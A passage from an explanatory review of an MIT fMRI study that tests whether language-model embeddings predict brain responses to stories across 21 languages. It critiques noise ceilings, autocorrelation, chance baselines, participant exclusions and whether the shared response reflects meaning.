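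The shared property could also be something other than meaning, such as a word's position in the text. Feghhi and colleagues mention a finding that the fMRI signal drifts upward at the start of a story. Many language models encode word position, so a regression could use it to predict the drift, and this would work in any language. To check for this, researchers fit simple features such as position or sentence length alongside the embeddings and measure how much the embeddings improve the prediction. They often use banded ridge regression, which gives each group of features its own penalty λ, because a single penalty can lead the regression to give a small group too little weight.

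### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because part of every recording is noise. Gallant Lab's *Compute the explainable variance* describes how to measure this noise by presenting the same material several times, since only the response to the material repeats each time. An encoding model makes the same prediction for every repetition, so it can predict only the part of the recording that repeats.

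If S is the variance of the repeating part and N the variance of the noise, the best possible correlation with a single recording is

r_max = √(S / (S + N))

Suppose the noise in a recording has three times the variance of the repeating part. The noise ceiling is then √(1/4) = 0.5. The MIT study's average correlation for left-out languages was 0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in a recording (0.22² ≈ 0.05). With a ceiling of 0.5, that would be 44 percent of the highest possible correlation.

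When people hear or read each story only once, as in many experiments, researchers can estimate the ceiling by predicting one person's responses from those of others given the same material. Caucheteux and King did this with 102 people who read sentences in the scanner. The ceiling averaged 0.060 across the brain, and embeddings from a middle layer of a language model reached 0.048, which is 80 percent of the ceiling.

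They also recorded the same people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. On these recordings, the language model scored 0.041, above the estimated ceiling of 0.020. The ceiling is meant to be the highest score a model can reach, so the estimate was evidently too low, perhaps because the other people's recordings were noisy too. A model's score as a percentage of the ceiling is therefore unreliable when the ceiling is poorly estimated.

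Some studies divide their scores by the ceiling before reporting them. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) divides by 0.32, which turns a correlation of 0.16 into a score of 0.5. Such a score is not directly comparable to a raw correlation from another study.

Raw correlations are also hard to compare because they depend heavily on the amount and quality of the data. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) uses 20 hours of listening from each of three people, and many voxels have correlations above 0.7. Binhuraib and colleagues found lower scores in people who moved their heads more. Averaging raises correlations, since noise that differs between voxels partly cancels out. The MIT team averaged the response over the whole left-hemisphere language network and over participants, so its correlation of 0.22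 is for a much less noisy signal than the single-voxel responses behind Caucheteux and King's 0.048.

### Why neighbouring scans resemble each other

The blood response to a single word lasts around 10 seconds, long enough to affect about five scans in a row. The content of a story also changes slowly. A scene at a tea party, for example, goes on for many sentences. Both effects make each scan similar to the ones just before and after it, which is called autocorrelation.

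Autocorrelation becomes a problem when researchers assign individual scans to the training and test data at random. The scan at 100 seconds may then be in the test set while those at 98 and 102 seconds are in the training set. A regression can predict the test scan fairly well from its neighbours if the features indicate which scans are close together in time. Embeddings do, because nearby words share much of their context.

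Feghhi and colleagues showed how large the effect can be, using recordings of people reading passages of three or four sentences, with one scan per sentence. They built features that recorded only which scans belonged to the same passage and how close together they were, and contained no language. When the scans were randomly shuffled, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The features accounted for about 82 percent of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63 percent in the other.

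The middle layers of the language model GPT2-XL predicted brain activity worst when the researchers shuffled the scans, but best when they kept each passage entirely within either the training or the test data.

Binhuraib and colleagues found the same inflation in recordings of people listening to long stories. Shuffled scans gave substantially higher scores than unbroken blocks of time, and removing the scans at the edges of each block lowered the scores further. Their library also includes a set of features based on time alone, in which the similarity of scans i and j is

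A_ij = exp(−|i − j| / ℓ)

ℓ controls how quickly the similarity fades. When ℓ is 5, neighbouring scans have a similarity of 0.82 and scans ten apart have 0.14. An encoding model built on these features shows how high a score timing alone can produce. A language model should score higher than that before anyone credits it with predicting language.

Cross-language transfer largely avoids this kind of leak. When a model is trained on Korean speakers and tested on Spanish speakers, no test scan has a neighbour in the training set. Autocorrelation can still affect the choice of λ. The reviewer in *Open reviews* noted that the software in the MIT study's first preprint chose λ by leaving out one scan at a time, with that scan's neighbours still in the training data. This could lead to a penalty poorly suited to new languages, which would be more likely to lower the transfer scores than to raise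 them.

Researchers also need to know what score to expect by chance. They often scramble the brain data, recalculate the correlation and check whether the real score is higher. Shuffling the order of individual scans makes this test too easy to pass. Predicted and measured brain activity both change slowly, so their few peaks can line up by luck. A shuffled curve jumps up and down at random and rarely matches the prediction for long, so the chance scores stay too close to zero.

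A circular shift avoids this. Researchers shift the whole recording in time by a random amount and move the part that runs past the end to the beginning. The curve stays smooth but no longer matches the words. Repeating this many times gives a range of chance scores. The reviewer recommended this method for the MIT study and found the way its first preprint randomized the recordings unclear.

### From English to other languages

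Neuroscientists first used encoding models to predict responses to still images, and over the past decade or so have extended them to language and continuous stories. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues, with Fedorenko as senior author, published an influential comparison of language models. According to Feghhi and colleagues, the team tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL did best, and on one set it accounted for 100 percent of the variance that could be explained given the noise in the data. The team took this as a sign that the brain, like GPT-2, may be tuned to predict the next word. Surprisingly, untrained models with random weights also predicted brain activity.

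Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings and weakened both findings. The original study had shuffled its scans, but when the passages were kept intact, sentence length and a sentence's position in the passage explained the success of the untrained GPT2-XL. Those two features, together with word embeddings that ignore context, also explained most of what the trained model could predict. Sentence structure and the senses of words in context added only a little. Language models do predict brain activity, but much of that success can come from fairly simple properties of the text.

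Caucheteux and King's 2022 study used readers of Dutch, although it is often grouped with the English studies. Models that were better at predicting words from context also tended to predict fMRI responses better, with an average correlation of 0.57. But the best word predictors predicted fMRI responses slightly less well than models that were a little worse at predicting words. De Varda and colleagues also build on work by Goldstein and colleagues, who argued in 2022 for "shared computational principles" between language models and the brain.

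It is not yet known whether the brain itself works by predicting words. The reviewer in *Open reviews* pointed out that a model might be good at predicting both words and brain activity for some other reason, such as having more training data. The MIT study's main claim does not depend on the answer, since it requires only embeddings that describe different languages in the same way.

*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, released in December 2025, compares the layers of language models with the timing of brain responses after each word. Across nine models, embeddings from deeper layers best match later brain responses. Larger models also generally predict brain activity better, as Binhuraib and colleagues confirmed for the language network with the Pythia family of models.

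Encoding models have been extended to new languages more slowly. Veerakone writes that they existed for only a few, including English, French and Chinese, when de Varda set out to build them for many more.

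## How were brain responses to 21 languages collected and prepared?

In Study I, de Varda and colleagues reused scans from the 2022 study of 45 languages, choosing speakers of 12 of them. In Study II, they scanned speakers of nine more languages. They then located the language network in each person's brain and reduced its activity to one curve per language for the encoding models to predict.

### The languages and their speakers

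This table sorts the languages by family and splits Indo-European into its branches:

| Family | Study I | Study II |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-European, Germanic | Afrikaans, Dutch, Norwegian | German |
| Indo-European, Romance | French, Romanian, Spanish | Italian, Portuguese |
| Indo-European, Indo-Iranian | Farsi, Marathi | Hindi |
| Indo-European, Balto-Slavic | Lithuanian | Polish, Russian |
| Afro-Asiatic | | Arabic |
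| Austroasiatic | Vietnamese | |
| Dravidian | Tamil | |
| Koreanic | | Korean |
| Sino-Tibetan | | Mandarin |
| Turkic | Turkish | |

Fifteen of the 21 languages are Indo-European, and each of the other six families has a single language. Indo-European accounts for well under a tenth of the world's languages but 71 percent of this sample, so an average over all 21 mostly reflects one family. (In fairness, nearly half of all people speak an Indo-European language.)

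The imbalance also makes some tests of transfer easier than others. When the team leaves out Spanish, the training data still includes French and Romanian, which also descend from Latin. Leaving out Tamil, Turkish or Vietnamese is a stricter test, because only these three have no relatives among the 12 languages of Study I. Removing every Indo-European language from the training data would make the Spanish test as strict, but it would leave only those three languages to train on. Study II adds Arabic, Korean and Mandarin, which are not related to English or to any language in Study I.

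The six languages outside Indo-European are very different from one another. Vietnamese and Mandarin are tonal and have few word endings. Turkish, Korean and Tamil build long words out of suffixes and usually put the verb last, and Arabic fits different vowels between the consonants of a root. A response shared by all six would be hard to explain by common ancestry. But the sample includes no sign languages, no indigenous languages of the Americas or Australia, and nothing from Niger-Congo or Austronesian, the two families with the most languages. A claim about "human languages" in general is an extrapolation from these 21, though a reasonable one.

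Few speakers of each language took part. In their first preprint, de Varda and colleagues report 24 participants in Study I and 27 in Study II, an average of two per language in Study I and three in Study II. Frontier, citing the preprint's third version, also gives two to three speakers per language. If those averages hold for every language, about 15 people represented the six languages outside Indo-European. As in the 2022 study, groups this small can reveal little about the differences between languages, which Fedorenko told MIT News she hoped to study next.

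Zada and colleagues instead divided 112 people among only three languages, which gives much better data on each language. The MIT design offers more chances to test whether a result holds in a new language, as the central claim requires. The error bars in the conference paper therefore show how much scores vary between languages. French, Romanian and Spanish may give similar scores because they are related, in which case treating them as separate observations would make the error bars too narrow.

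### What the participants heard

In Study I, participants listened to a passage from *Alice in Wonderland* in their native language. The recordings came from a collection that Fedorenko's laboratory, EvLab, has built up over several years. EvLab used speech rather than text so that children and people who cannot read could also take part, and chose a woman to read each passage because its researchers thought this would suit children better.

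The collection contains short passages of 15 to 30 seconds and long ones of about five to six minutes. De Varda and colleagues call their stimulus "a short passage" in the conference paper, but it was probably one of the long ones. At one image every 2 seconds, a 30-second clip yields 15 images, far too few to fit and test an encoding model, while a long passage yields 150 to 180. If they did use long passages, Study I contains only about an hour of different speech in total.

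If everyone heard the same part of the book, a predictor tested on a scene in Spanish would already have been fitted to French speakers' responses to that scene. Success would still suggest that French and Spanish speakers respond alike to the scene, but it would be weaker evidence that the predictor works on new content. Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who commented on the first preprint in *Open reviews* and co-authored Zada and colleagues' study, understood the passages to differ between languages.

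Study II partly avoids this problem. Its nine new groups also listened to passages, but the team tried to predict their responses using predictors fitted on three older sets of brain responses to English, as well as on the data from Study I. One of the English sets comes from people listening to stories, and the other two come from people reading sentences. When a predictor fitted on English readers is tested on the new groups, the language, people and text all change, and so does the task, from reading to listening.

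### Locating the network with English

According to the first preprint, Study I used the English localizer to keep its results comparable with earlier studies and because previous work had found that a localizer works well in any language a person speaks fluently.

Nastase considered this a fair simplification but pointed out that any bias would favour the study's conclusion. If some voxels in a Tamil speaker's brain respond to both Tamil and English, and others respond to Tamil alone, an English task selects only the first group. The data are then less likely to include anything peculiar to Tamil, which makes Tamil speakers' responses look more like everyone else's than they really are.

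Nastase suspected that a Tamil localizer would pick out similar areas anyway, and other work from the laboratory supports this. Wolna and colleagues used the English task to select areas in 86 people, 66 of whom were native speakers of languages other than English. The core areas responded more strongly to intact Alice passages in the person's native language than to the degraded versions. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, which pools data from 806 people and ten versions of the localizer, reports that an atlas based on the most common version alone is nearly identical to one that draws on the others.

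These results make a large bias unlikely, but they do not rule out a small one. They show that the tissue the English localizer selects also responds to other languages, while the concern is about tissue it misses. To measure that, researchers would have to run both localizers in the same people and compare the voxels. EvLab is well placed to do this, because the 66 native speakers of other languages in Wolna and colleagues' study did both tasks, some of them as part of the 2022 study, and the lab offers Alice localizers in more than 40 languages.

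Nastase couldn't tell from the first preprint whether the team had used English localizers in Study II, and suggested repeating the main analysis with localizers in the participants' own languages. De Varda and colleagues do not report such an analysis in the later conference paper, and write only that they defined the network functionally.

### From thousands of voxels to one curve

Wolna and colleagues describe the laboratory's usual procedure for cleaning scans before analysis. Software lines up each image with the first and flags those in which the head moved more than 0.9 millimetres. It then stretches each brain image to fit a common template and blurs it slightly, which reduces noise but also removes some fine detail.

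The localizer then selects the language voxels, about 1,670 per person in the zones that Wolna and colleagues drew. The count ranges from 155 in the smallest frontal zone to about 660 in the rear temporal one. De Varda and colleagues averaged the voxels in each area and then averaged the areas, so each image of a person's brain became a single number. Finally, they averaged the results across people who had heard the same language. A five-minute passage in Turkish, for example, became a list of about 150 numbers.

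Some of this averaging is hard to avoid. To test a predictor on new people, researchers need a measurement they can match across brains. They can match the average response of a whole frontal area, but a single voxel in one person's area has no particular counterpart in anyone else's.

Averaging the five areas was more of a choice, since each area has a counterpart in every brain and the team could have predicted each one separately. Nastase thought the team averaged them because it expected the areas to behave alike and was already testing many models. There were 20 models, each with many layers, so separate results for each area would have required many more comparisons.

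Averaging the 1,670 voxels also reduces noise, but by less than it would if each voxel's noise were independent. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, and a head movement or a deep breath can affect all of them at once.

Averaging responses across brain areas can hide differences between them. Suppose a frontal area responds to three scenes with strengths of 2, 0 and 1, and a temporal area responds with 0, 2 and 1. Both areas distinguish the scenes, but their average is 1 for every scene, which leaves an encoding model no variation to predict. Complete cancellation is unlikely in the language network, where responses in different areas tend to rise and fall together, but averaging would still remove smaller differences between areas.

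Averaging also removes differences between voxels within an area. Two sentences that activate different voxels to the same total extent would look the same in the averaged curve. The encoding models therefore predict how active the network is as a whole from moment to moment, not the finer patterns that might distinguish a sentence about a rabbit from one about a queen. If meaning is what carries over between languages, "a shared meaning component" in this study can refer only to whatever part of meaning makes the whole network more or less active.

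Nastase had hoped for brain maps, or at least results for each area. The first preprint does compare the two sides of the brain, with a correlation of 0.35 in the language areas on the left and 0.34 in the matching areas on the right. The preprint describes this as a slight decrease, but Nastase considered the two numbers equivalent and found that surprising. Both are higher than the averages of 0.22 and 0.23 over all 20 models, perhaps because they come from one of the better models.

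This is surprising because activity during the *Alice* recordings was generally stronger on the left in the 2022 study, as Scimex reports. The right-hand areas may respond to the same content more weakly, which would not lower the correlation because correlation ignores the size of a response. Or the predictions may partly capture something that affects much of the brain, such as changes in alertness as the story becomes more or less exciting. Maps would help to decide between these explanations, because the second would become more likely if a predictor did equally well in regions that have little to do with language.

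The last step is the 6-second shift, which accounts for the delay in the blood response. Nastase found the preprint's description of this step confusing because the next sentence discusses the comparison between listeners. That comparison needs no shift, since two people who hear the same recording respond with much the same delay.

### Excluding listeners who disagreed

The team used that comparison to decide who stayed in the study, correlating the curves of people who had heard the same passage in the same language and excluding those whose curves were not positively correlated. This is reasonable up to a point, because an encoding model makes one prediction for a passage and cannot predict two listeners' responses if those responses have nothing in common.

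Roughly a third of the correlations were negative, some strongly so. Nastase wondered whether the cause could be the way the team had defined the language areas or an error in timing. Chance could also explain many of the negative values. Neighbouring images in a recording resemble each other, so a recording contains fewer independent images than its total. If it contains the equivalent of 30, the correlation between two listeners varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√29, or 0.19. If the true correlation were 0.08 for every pair, about a third of the measured values would then fall below zero.

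A true correlation of 0.08 would mean that the noise in one person's curve has 11.5 times the variance of the part that the two listeners share. Averaging n people divides the variance of the noise by n, if the noise is independent between people, so the noise ceiling becomes

r_max = √(S / (S + N/n))

With S = 1 and N = 11.5, the ceiling is 0.28 for one person, 0.38 for the average of two and 0.45 for the average of three. The real noise level may well be different, but the example shows why the team had reason to average people, and why a language with three listeners should score higher than one with two even if all their brains respond identically. Comparisons between Study I and Study II scores have to allow for the number of listeners.

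The exclusions raise the average score because the remaining participants have cleaner data. The correlation of 0.22 includes only listeners whose responses agreed with someone else's, and it would probably be lower if everyone scanned were included. However, the rule does not directly select for the main finding, because it compares speakers of the same language with each other and does not use the language models or other languages. Two Norwegian speakers could agree perfectly with each other and still respond quite differently from Tamil speakers.

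If speakers of some language varied more in their responses to a story, that language would be more likely to drop out, which could indirectly make the remaining set look more uniform than the original. With only two listeners per language, the team also cannot tell which one is unusual, so a single bad recording can remove a whole language.

Study I used only 12 of the 45 languages, representing four of the 12 families. Nastase worried that losing so much data would trouble readers. Disagreement between listeners probably does not explain the whole loss. If a third of the languages had failed the test, 30 would have remained. Some languages in the 2022 study had only one speaker, who could not be compared with anyone. Others may have been excluded for different reasons, such as missing transcripts or the models handling them badly.

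The MIT study could have used a less strict rule for excluding participants. *The Language Network Reliably "Tracks" Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli*, another study of the language network, excluded people only if the localizer found fewer than 100 clearly responsive voxels, which removed two of 49 participants. Because the localizer is a separate scan, this rule also avoids using the data that the researchers want to explain to decide whom to exclude.

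The new recordings provide a partial check. De Varda and colleagues call the nine languages of Study II "previously untested", which must mean absent from Study I, because the 2022 collection already included at least Arabic. Study I excluded those Arabic recordings, but Study II tested the language with new speakers. A more direct check would be to run the encoding models on the excluded recordings too and report both sets of scores.

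## How well did prediction carry over to new languages?

De Varda and colleagues tested cross-language transfer twice. In Study I, they fitted encoding models on 11 of the 12 languages and tested them on the twelfth. In Study II, they fitted models on older recordings, mainly of English speakers, and tested them on nine more languages. The predictions were better than chance in both studies, though the correlations were modest.

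### Twelve languages, each left out in turn

Study I compared two ways of fitting, which de Varda (2025) called "within" and "across" in a thread about the first preprint. The "within" test left out one segment of a recording at a time, and the "across" test left out one whole language at a time.

The team ran both tests with all 20 language models, and the conference paper plots the score of each model's best layer. Every model predicted brain activity above chance in both tests (p < 0.001), meaning scores this high would occur less than once in a thousand tries if the predictions were unrelated to the brain activity. Prediction also transferred across language families.

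The conference paper shows the correlations only in a graph. According to Frontier, the third version of the preprint gives an average correlation across models of about 0.23 within a language and 0.22 for a language left out. These figures are second-hand, and little can be concluded from the difference of 0.01. The higher correlation of 0.35 in the first preprint may come from the within-language test alone, or the scores may have fallen as the team revised its analysis.

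The average over 20 models probably understates what speakers' brains have in common, because some of the models align languages poorly and would transfer badly even if every brain responded identically. The best-aligned models, which score above the average, are a better guide.

### How much is a correlation of 0.22?

A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in the recordings, but much of the rest is noise. Similar raw scores were close to the maximum that noise allowed in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which used recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. The multilingual model XLM-R reached correlations of 0.19 to 0.21, and the noise ceilings were 0.23 to 0.25, so it achieved just over 80 percent of the possible score in each language.

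The ceiling in the MIT study is probably higher, because the team averaged many voxels and two or three people, whereas Guo and colleagues predicted single voxels. In the earlier example, the ceiling was 0.38 for the average of two listeners and 0.45 for three. A score of 0.22 would be a little over half of the first ceiling and just under half of the second. The encoding model would then account for between a quarter and a third of the variance that any model could explain. The true noise level could easily be different, but the model clearly shouldn't be judged by the 5 percent of total variance it explains.

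The score's consistency matters more than its size for judging whether languages share anything. The researchers did not adjust the weights to the left-out language, so the weights cannot reflect noise in its recordings. If Turkish speakers' brains had nothing in common with the others, the weights would do about as well on Turkish as random ones, and the score would average near zero.

A single language proves little, however. At the smoothness assumed earlier (the equivalent of 30 independent images), chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.19, so a correlation of 0.22 or more would occur by luck about one time in eight. The average over 12 languages is much steadier, because each language had its own listeners and their noise is independent. Its standard deviation is

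0.19 / √12 ≈ 0.05

An average of 0.22 is about four standard deviations above zero, which would almost never happen by chance. Testing 20 models adds less evidence than it seems to, because all of them predict the same 12 curves.

Tamil, Turkish and Vietnamese were the only languages in Study I unrelated to any of the others. By the same calculation, an average over these three has a standard deviation of 0.11, so a score of 0.22 would be only two standard deviations above zero. The evidence that prediction carries over at all is therefore much stronger than the evidence from Study I that it carries over between unrelated languages.

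### From English readers to Korean listeners

A predictor might succeed in Study I because of something peculiar to *Alice in Wonderland* or the recordings. In Study II, the team fitted encoding models on four separate sources and tested each on speakers of the nine new languages.

One source was the data from Study I, and the other three were sets of recordings from English speakers:

- **Pereira2018** comes from people reading short passages, one sentence at a time. Each sentence stayed on the screen for 4 seconds, followed by a 4-second pause, according to Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. The data contain one brain response per sentence.
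- **Tuckute2024** also comes from people reading sentences. Tuckute and her co-authors collected it for a study that used language models to find sentences that activate the language network strongly or weakly.
- **NatStories** comes from people listening to stories. De Varda and colleagues credit it to a 2014 study by Blank and others. Hadidi and colleagues describe that study's data as recordings of five people who heard eight stories.

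Encoding models from all four sources predicted the new listeners' brain activity. The most impressive transfer was from reading to listening. The Pereira2018 participants read isolated English sentences in silence, with a pause after each one, while the Korean participants heard a continuous story. Because the encoding model was fitted on silent reading, its predictions for Korean can't have relied on the loudness or melody of a voice.

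Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed two sets of English recordings, Pereira2018 and the 2014 story data, and found that simple properties, especially position in the text and word rate, predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models. Position is unlikely to explain the transfer from Pereira2018, because a sentence's place in a passage of three or four sentences has no obvious counterpart in a story lasting several minutes. Word rate is more of a concern, because if the language network responds more strongly when more words arrive per second, an encoding model could learn this from English and apply it to any language.

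The conference paper plots the Study II results as averages over the nine languages, six of which are Indo-European, like English. This average could be well above zero even if transfer to Korean failed. According to Frontier's summary of the published study, transfer held across language families, types of material and methods of presentation. Separate scores for Arabic, Korean and Mandarin would show most directly how well a predictor fitted on English works for unrelated languages.

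### Which language models did best?

Within a language, causal models did better than masked and encoder–decoder models. Models with more parameters also scored higher, as did those that were better at predicting the next word. The usual measure of that ability is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and N is the number of words. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and lower perplexity is better.

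The models that placed translations closest together gave the best predictions for left-out languages, while next-word prediction apparently made little difference, as Samuel Nastase notes in *Open review of de Varda and colleagues* (2025). Alignment makes sense as a factor because transfer depends on the model coding both languages alike. Its role also counts against some uninteresting explanations of the transfer. If the predictions relied on a slow drift in the scanner signal, for instance, it should hardly matter whether a model gives *dog* and *perro* similar embeddings.

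These rankings are based on 20 models from only eight architectures, so they rest on fewer than 20 independent cases. To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, a correlation between two properties of the models needs to exceed 0.44 with 20 independent models, but 0.71 with eight.

Models that differ in training task also tend to differ in size and training data. Among the models Guo and colleagues tested, the masked model mBERT has 110 million parameters and the causal model BLOOM has 7 billion. If BLOOM does better than mBERT, the reason could be its size, its training data or its training task. Guo and colleagues also found an exception to the MIT ranking. XLM-R, a masked model with 560 million parameters, predicted brain activity slightly better than BLOOM in all three languages.

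The way researchers extract embeddings can affect the ranking too. Hadidi and colleagues compared 42 contextual models on English recordings, keeping neighbouring scans together and using the best extraction method for each model. Causal models no longer had a consistent advantage over masked ones. Earlier work had taken only the last token's embedding, which probably suits causal models better, because only their last token can draw on the whole text.

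### Does the brain predict the next word?

The within-language ranking doesn't imply that the brain works by predicting the next word, as a causal language model does. Antonello and Huth (2024) explain why in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*. They used brain recordings from five people who had each listened to about five hours of English podcasts. They built encoding models from 97 sets of embeddings, which came from language models, translation models and simpler tools such as one that labels parts of speech.

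Embeddings that were better for predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 97 sets of embeddings. But Antonello and Huth found a similar correlation, 0.86, between brain prediction and a measure of how generally useful each set was. To calculate this measure, they compressed the relevant information about the words in each set into 20 numbers and tested how well those numbers predicted the other 96 sets.

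They then measured how well the 20 numbers predicted the internal representations of a model that translates English into German, and this had a correlation of 0.78 with brain prediction. By the same reasoning as before, the brain's goal in listening to English would be to translate it into German, but none of the five listeners spoke fluent German. A better explanation is that good embeddings capture many properties of language, and these help with next-word prediction, translation and brain prediction.

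Comparing the layers of a single model gives further reason for doubt. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the last layer predicts the next word best, but the ninth predicts brain activity best. When Antonello and Huth gave an encoding model both layers, the last one added nothing to what the ninth explained. The MIT team likewise got its best scores from intermediate-to-deep layers, both in the within-language test and in transfer. Layer effects may be small, though. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* found similar scores at every depth for listeners of Mandarin, English and French. In that study, too, changes in next-word prediction from layer to layer did not match changes in brain prediction.

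Supporters of the prediction account also cite evidence that brain activity recorded before a word begins is related to that word's embedding. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) describes a reanalysis by Schönmann and colleagues that weakens this evidence too. Neighbouring words depend on each other, as in "Statue of Liberty", so the words a person has already heard contain information about the next one. Schönmann and colleagues found the same relationship to upcoming words in systems that represent only the current word or sound and make no predictions.

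This makes the ranking of models in the MIT study weak evidence about how the brain works. Antonello and Huth say explicitly that the brain may still predict words.

### Are 0.23 and 0.22 comparable?

The two averages are so close that one might conclude that almost everything an encoding model can predict is common to all languages. The tests differ in too many ways for that. Guo and colleagues put the MIT stimulus at about 4.5 minutes, which is 135 images at one every 2 seconds. If the team used ten segments, as Nastase's comments on the preprint's diagram suggest, the two tests compare as follows:

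| | Within-language prediction | Cross-language transfer | Score that benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images for fitting | about 120 | about 1,500 | Transfer |
| Languages for fitting | 1 | 11 | Transfer |
| People in the test | Same as in the fitting | New | Within-language |
| Test passage | Continues the fitting passage | Separate recording | Within-language |

An encoding model with hundreds of features learns poorly from 120 images. Suppose a model fitted on several hours of Turkish would reach a correlation of 0.35 in Turkish, but one fitted on 120 images reaches only 0.23. A transfer score of 0.22 would then look almost as good as the within-language score, even though the Turkish recordings contain much that models trained on the other languages can't predict. The variety of the 11 languages also helps transfer, because quirks of single recordings tend to cancel out.

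Transfer is also at a disadvantage because the weights have to work on new people, whereas in the within-language test they can adapt to the two or three people who supplied the fitting data. Nastase also couldn't tell how the team had combined the 11 languages, for example by joining their recordings end to end or averaging them.

The passages may give the within-language test another advantage. Embeddings reflect the preceding text, so the first words of a test segment can carry information from the segment before it, which the encoding model was fitted on. The first preprint included a control that started each segment with no earlier context. Judging from Nastase's comments, within-language scores fell. The overlap may have inflated the original scores, or embeddings may just be worse without context. He proposed running the same control on transfer between languages, where there is no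 such overlap. If those scores fell by a similar amount, the loss of context would be the likelier cause.

A fairer comparison would use the same amount of fitting data in both tests and predict responses in new people. The team could draw 120 images at random from blocks of the other 11 recordings and see how much the transfer score drops. For the within-language test, it could fit the model to one Turkish speaker's response to the start of the passage and predict another speaker's response to the end. With so few people per language, each curve would be very noisy. Zada and colleagues' design suits this comparison better because larger groups heard the same long story in three languages and the researchers fitted each encoding model on one language alone.

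These problems affect the estimate of how much of the response is shared, which relies on comparing the transfer score with 0.23. They have little bearing on whether any of it is shared, since that depends on the transfer score being above chance.

### What counts as chance?

The chance level therefore needs closer scrutiny. The first preprint left it unclear whether the team had shuffled individual images, a method that makes chance scores too small. With 135 shuffled images, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the real recording is as smooth as assumed above, the correct figure is 0.19. In that case, using 0.09 would make an unremarkable correlation of 0.22 in one language look highly significant.

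A faulty baseline is less of a problem for the average over 12 languages than for single languages. In the calculation above, which already allowed for smoothness, the average was about four standard deviations above zero. It would still be almost three above if each recording contained the equivalent of only 15 independent images. A faulty baseline could therefore have made the p-values too small and could seriously mislead anyone looking at single languages, but it is unlikely to have created the overall result.

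Nastase suggested phase randomization as an alternative to the circular shift. This method splits the signal into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. He also asked whether the team had randomized the data only once. The chance score from a single randomization could happen to be high or low, so many randomizations, such as a thousand, are needed to show how widely chance scores vary. A recording of 135 images allows only 134 different circular shifts, too few to reach p below 0.001 for one language, but shifting all 12 recordings independently gives more than enough combinations.

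The conference paper, which appeared four months after the review, describes the same two tests. Neither it nor the abstract of the revised preprint, *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component in Brain Responses*, mentions matched fitting data or a baseline that preserves smoothness. Both texts are short, so the team may well have made these changes without describing them there. The first preprint's code is on OSF, a public repository for research materials, and only one of these checks, a larger within-language test, would require new scans.

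## Is the shared part meaning, or something else?

Cross-language transfer shows that people's brains respond to different languages in partly the same way, but not what they respond to. A predictor fitted on French speakers could work for Vietnamese speakers because both groups follow the story, or because both groups' brains react to rare words or the ends of sentences. De Varda and colleagues have ruled out some explanations other than meaning, but not all.

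### The case for meaning

The shared part could reflect word length and word frequency (how often a word occurs in ordinary text) rather than meaning. Long and rare words probably take more effort to process in any language, and a passage full of them tends to have many in translation too. An encoding model could therefore learn from French that rare words go with more activity and apply this to Vietnamese without using the plot. De Varda and colleagues report in the conference paper that control analyses ruled out both explanations.

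Length and frequency are hard to compare across languages, though. Turkish often expresses a whole phrase in one word, such as *evlerimizden* ("from our houses"), so many of its word forms are long and rare. A rule learned from French word lengths and frequencies might fail in Turkish even if effort drives brain activity in both languages. The control is therefore convincing for length and frequency, but less so for effort in general.

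The researchers also considered whether the shared component came from grammar or sound. If it came from grammar, a predictor fitted on Spanish should work better for Romanian than for Tamil. They found no evidence that similarity in syntax or phonology (sound structure) explained the transfer across languages.

Their comparison of language models also fits the meaning account, since the models that represented translations most alike transferred best. But a sentence and its translation also tend to be similar in length and contain the same names, so a model could place them close together partly for those reasons.

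The researchers apparently ran a further test in which they changed the order of words in sentences. Venzhega (2026) mentions it in *Scientists report similar brain responses to different languages*, an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, but neither the conference paper nor the abstract of the revised preprint does, so it may be a later addition. The participants heard ordinary recordings, so the researchers most likely scrambled the text they gave to the language models and left the brain data unchanged.

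If transfer between languages survived scrambling the words, the useful information would be mostly in which words occur. A sharp drop would suggest that how the words combine also matters, although the models might produce poor embeddings simply because scrambled text is unlike anything they were trained on. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) cite earlier studies in *When word order matters* in which shuffling the words lowered brain prediction only modestly. The effect should also vary between languages, because scrambling "the dog bit the man" removes the information about who bit whom, while a scrambled Russian version would keep it in the word endings.

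### Why grammar is hard to rule out

The failure to find an effect of grammatical similarity is weak evidence that there is none. Study I included 12 languages, and a correlation across 12 cases has to exceed 0.58 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the true correlation between grammatical similarity and transfer were 0.5, a large effect, a study of this size would fail to detect it about six times in ten.

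Noise in the transfer scores makes detection harder still. The earlier estimate put the noise in a single language's score at a standard deviation of 0.19. Suppose grammar completely determined how well each language transfers, and the true scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation the team could expect to measure would then be only

0.05 / √(0.05² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.25

Twelve languages would reveal a correlation that small about one time in eight.

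Comparing pairs of languages doesn't solve the problem. Twelve languages form 66 pairs, but each language appears in 11 of them, so one bad Tamil recording lowers 11 scores. Guo and colleagues estimate that *k* languages provide only about *k* − 3 independent pieces of evidence after allowing for an average and two other influences. They recommend at least 10 languages for a test of grammatical distance. The MIT study meets that minimum, but Guo and colleagues had around 100 minutes of recordings from each of dozens of people per language, and noisier data require more languages.

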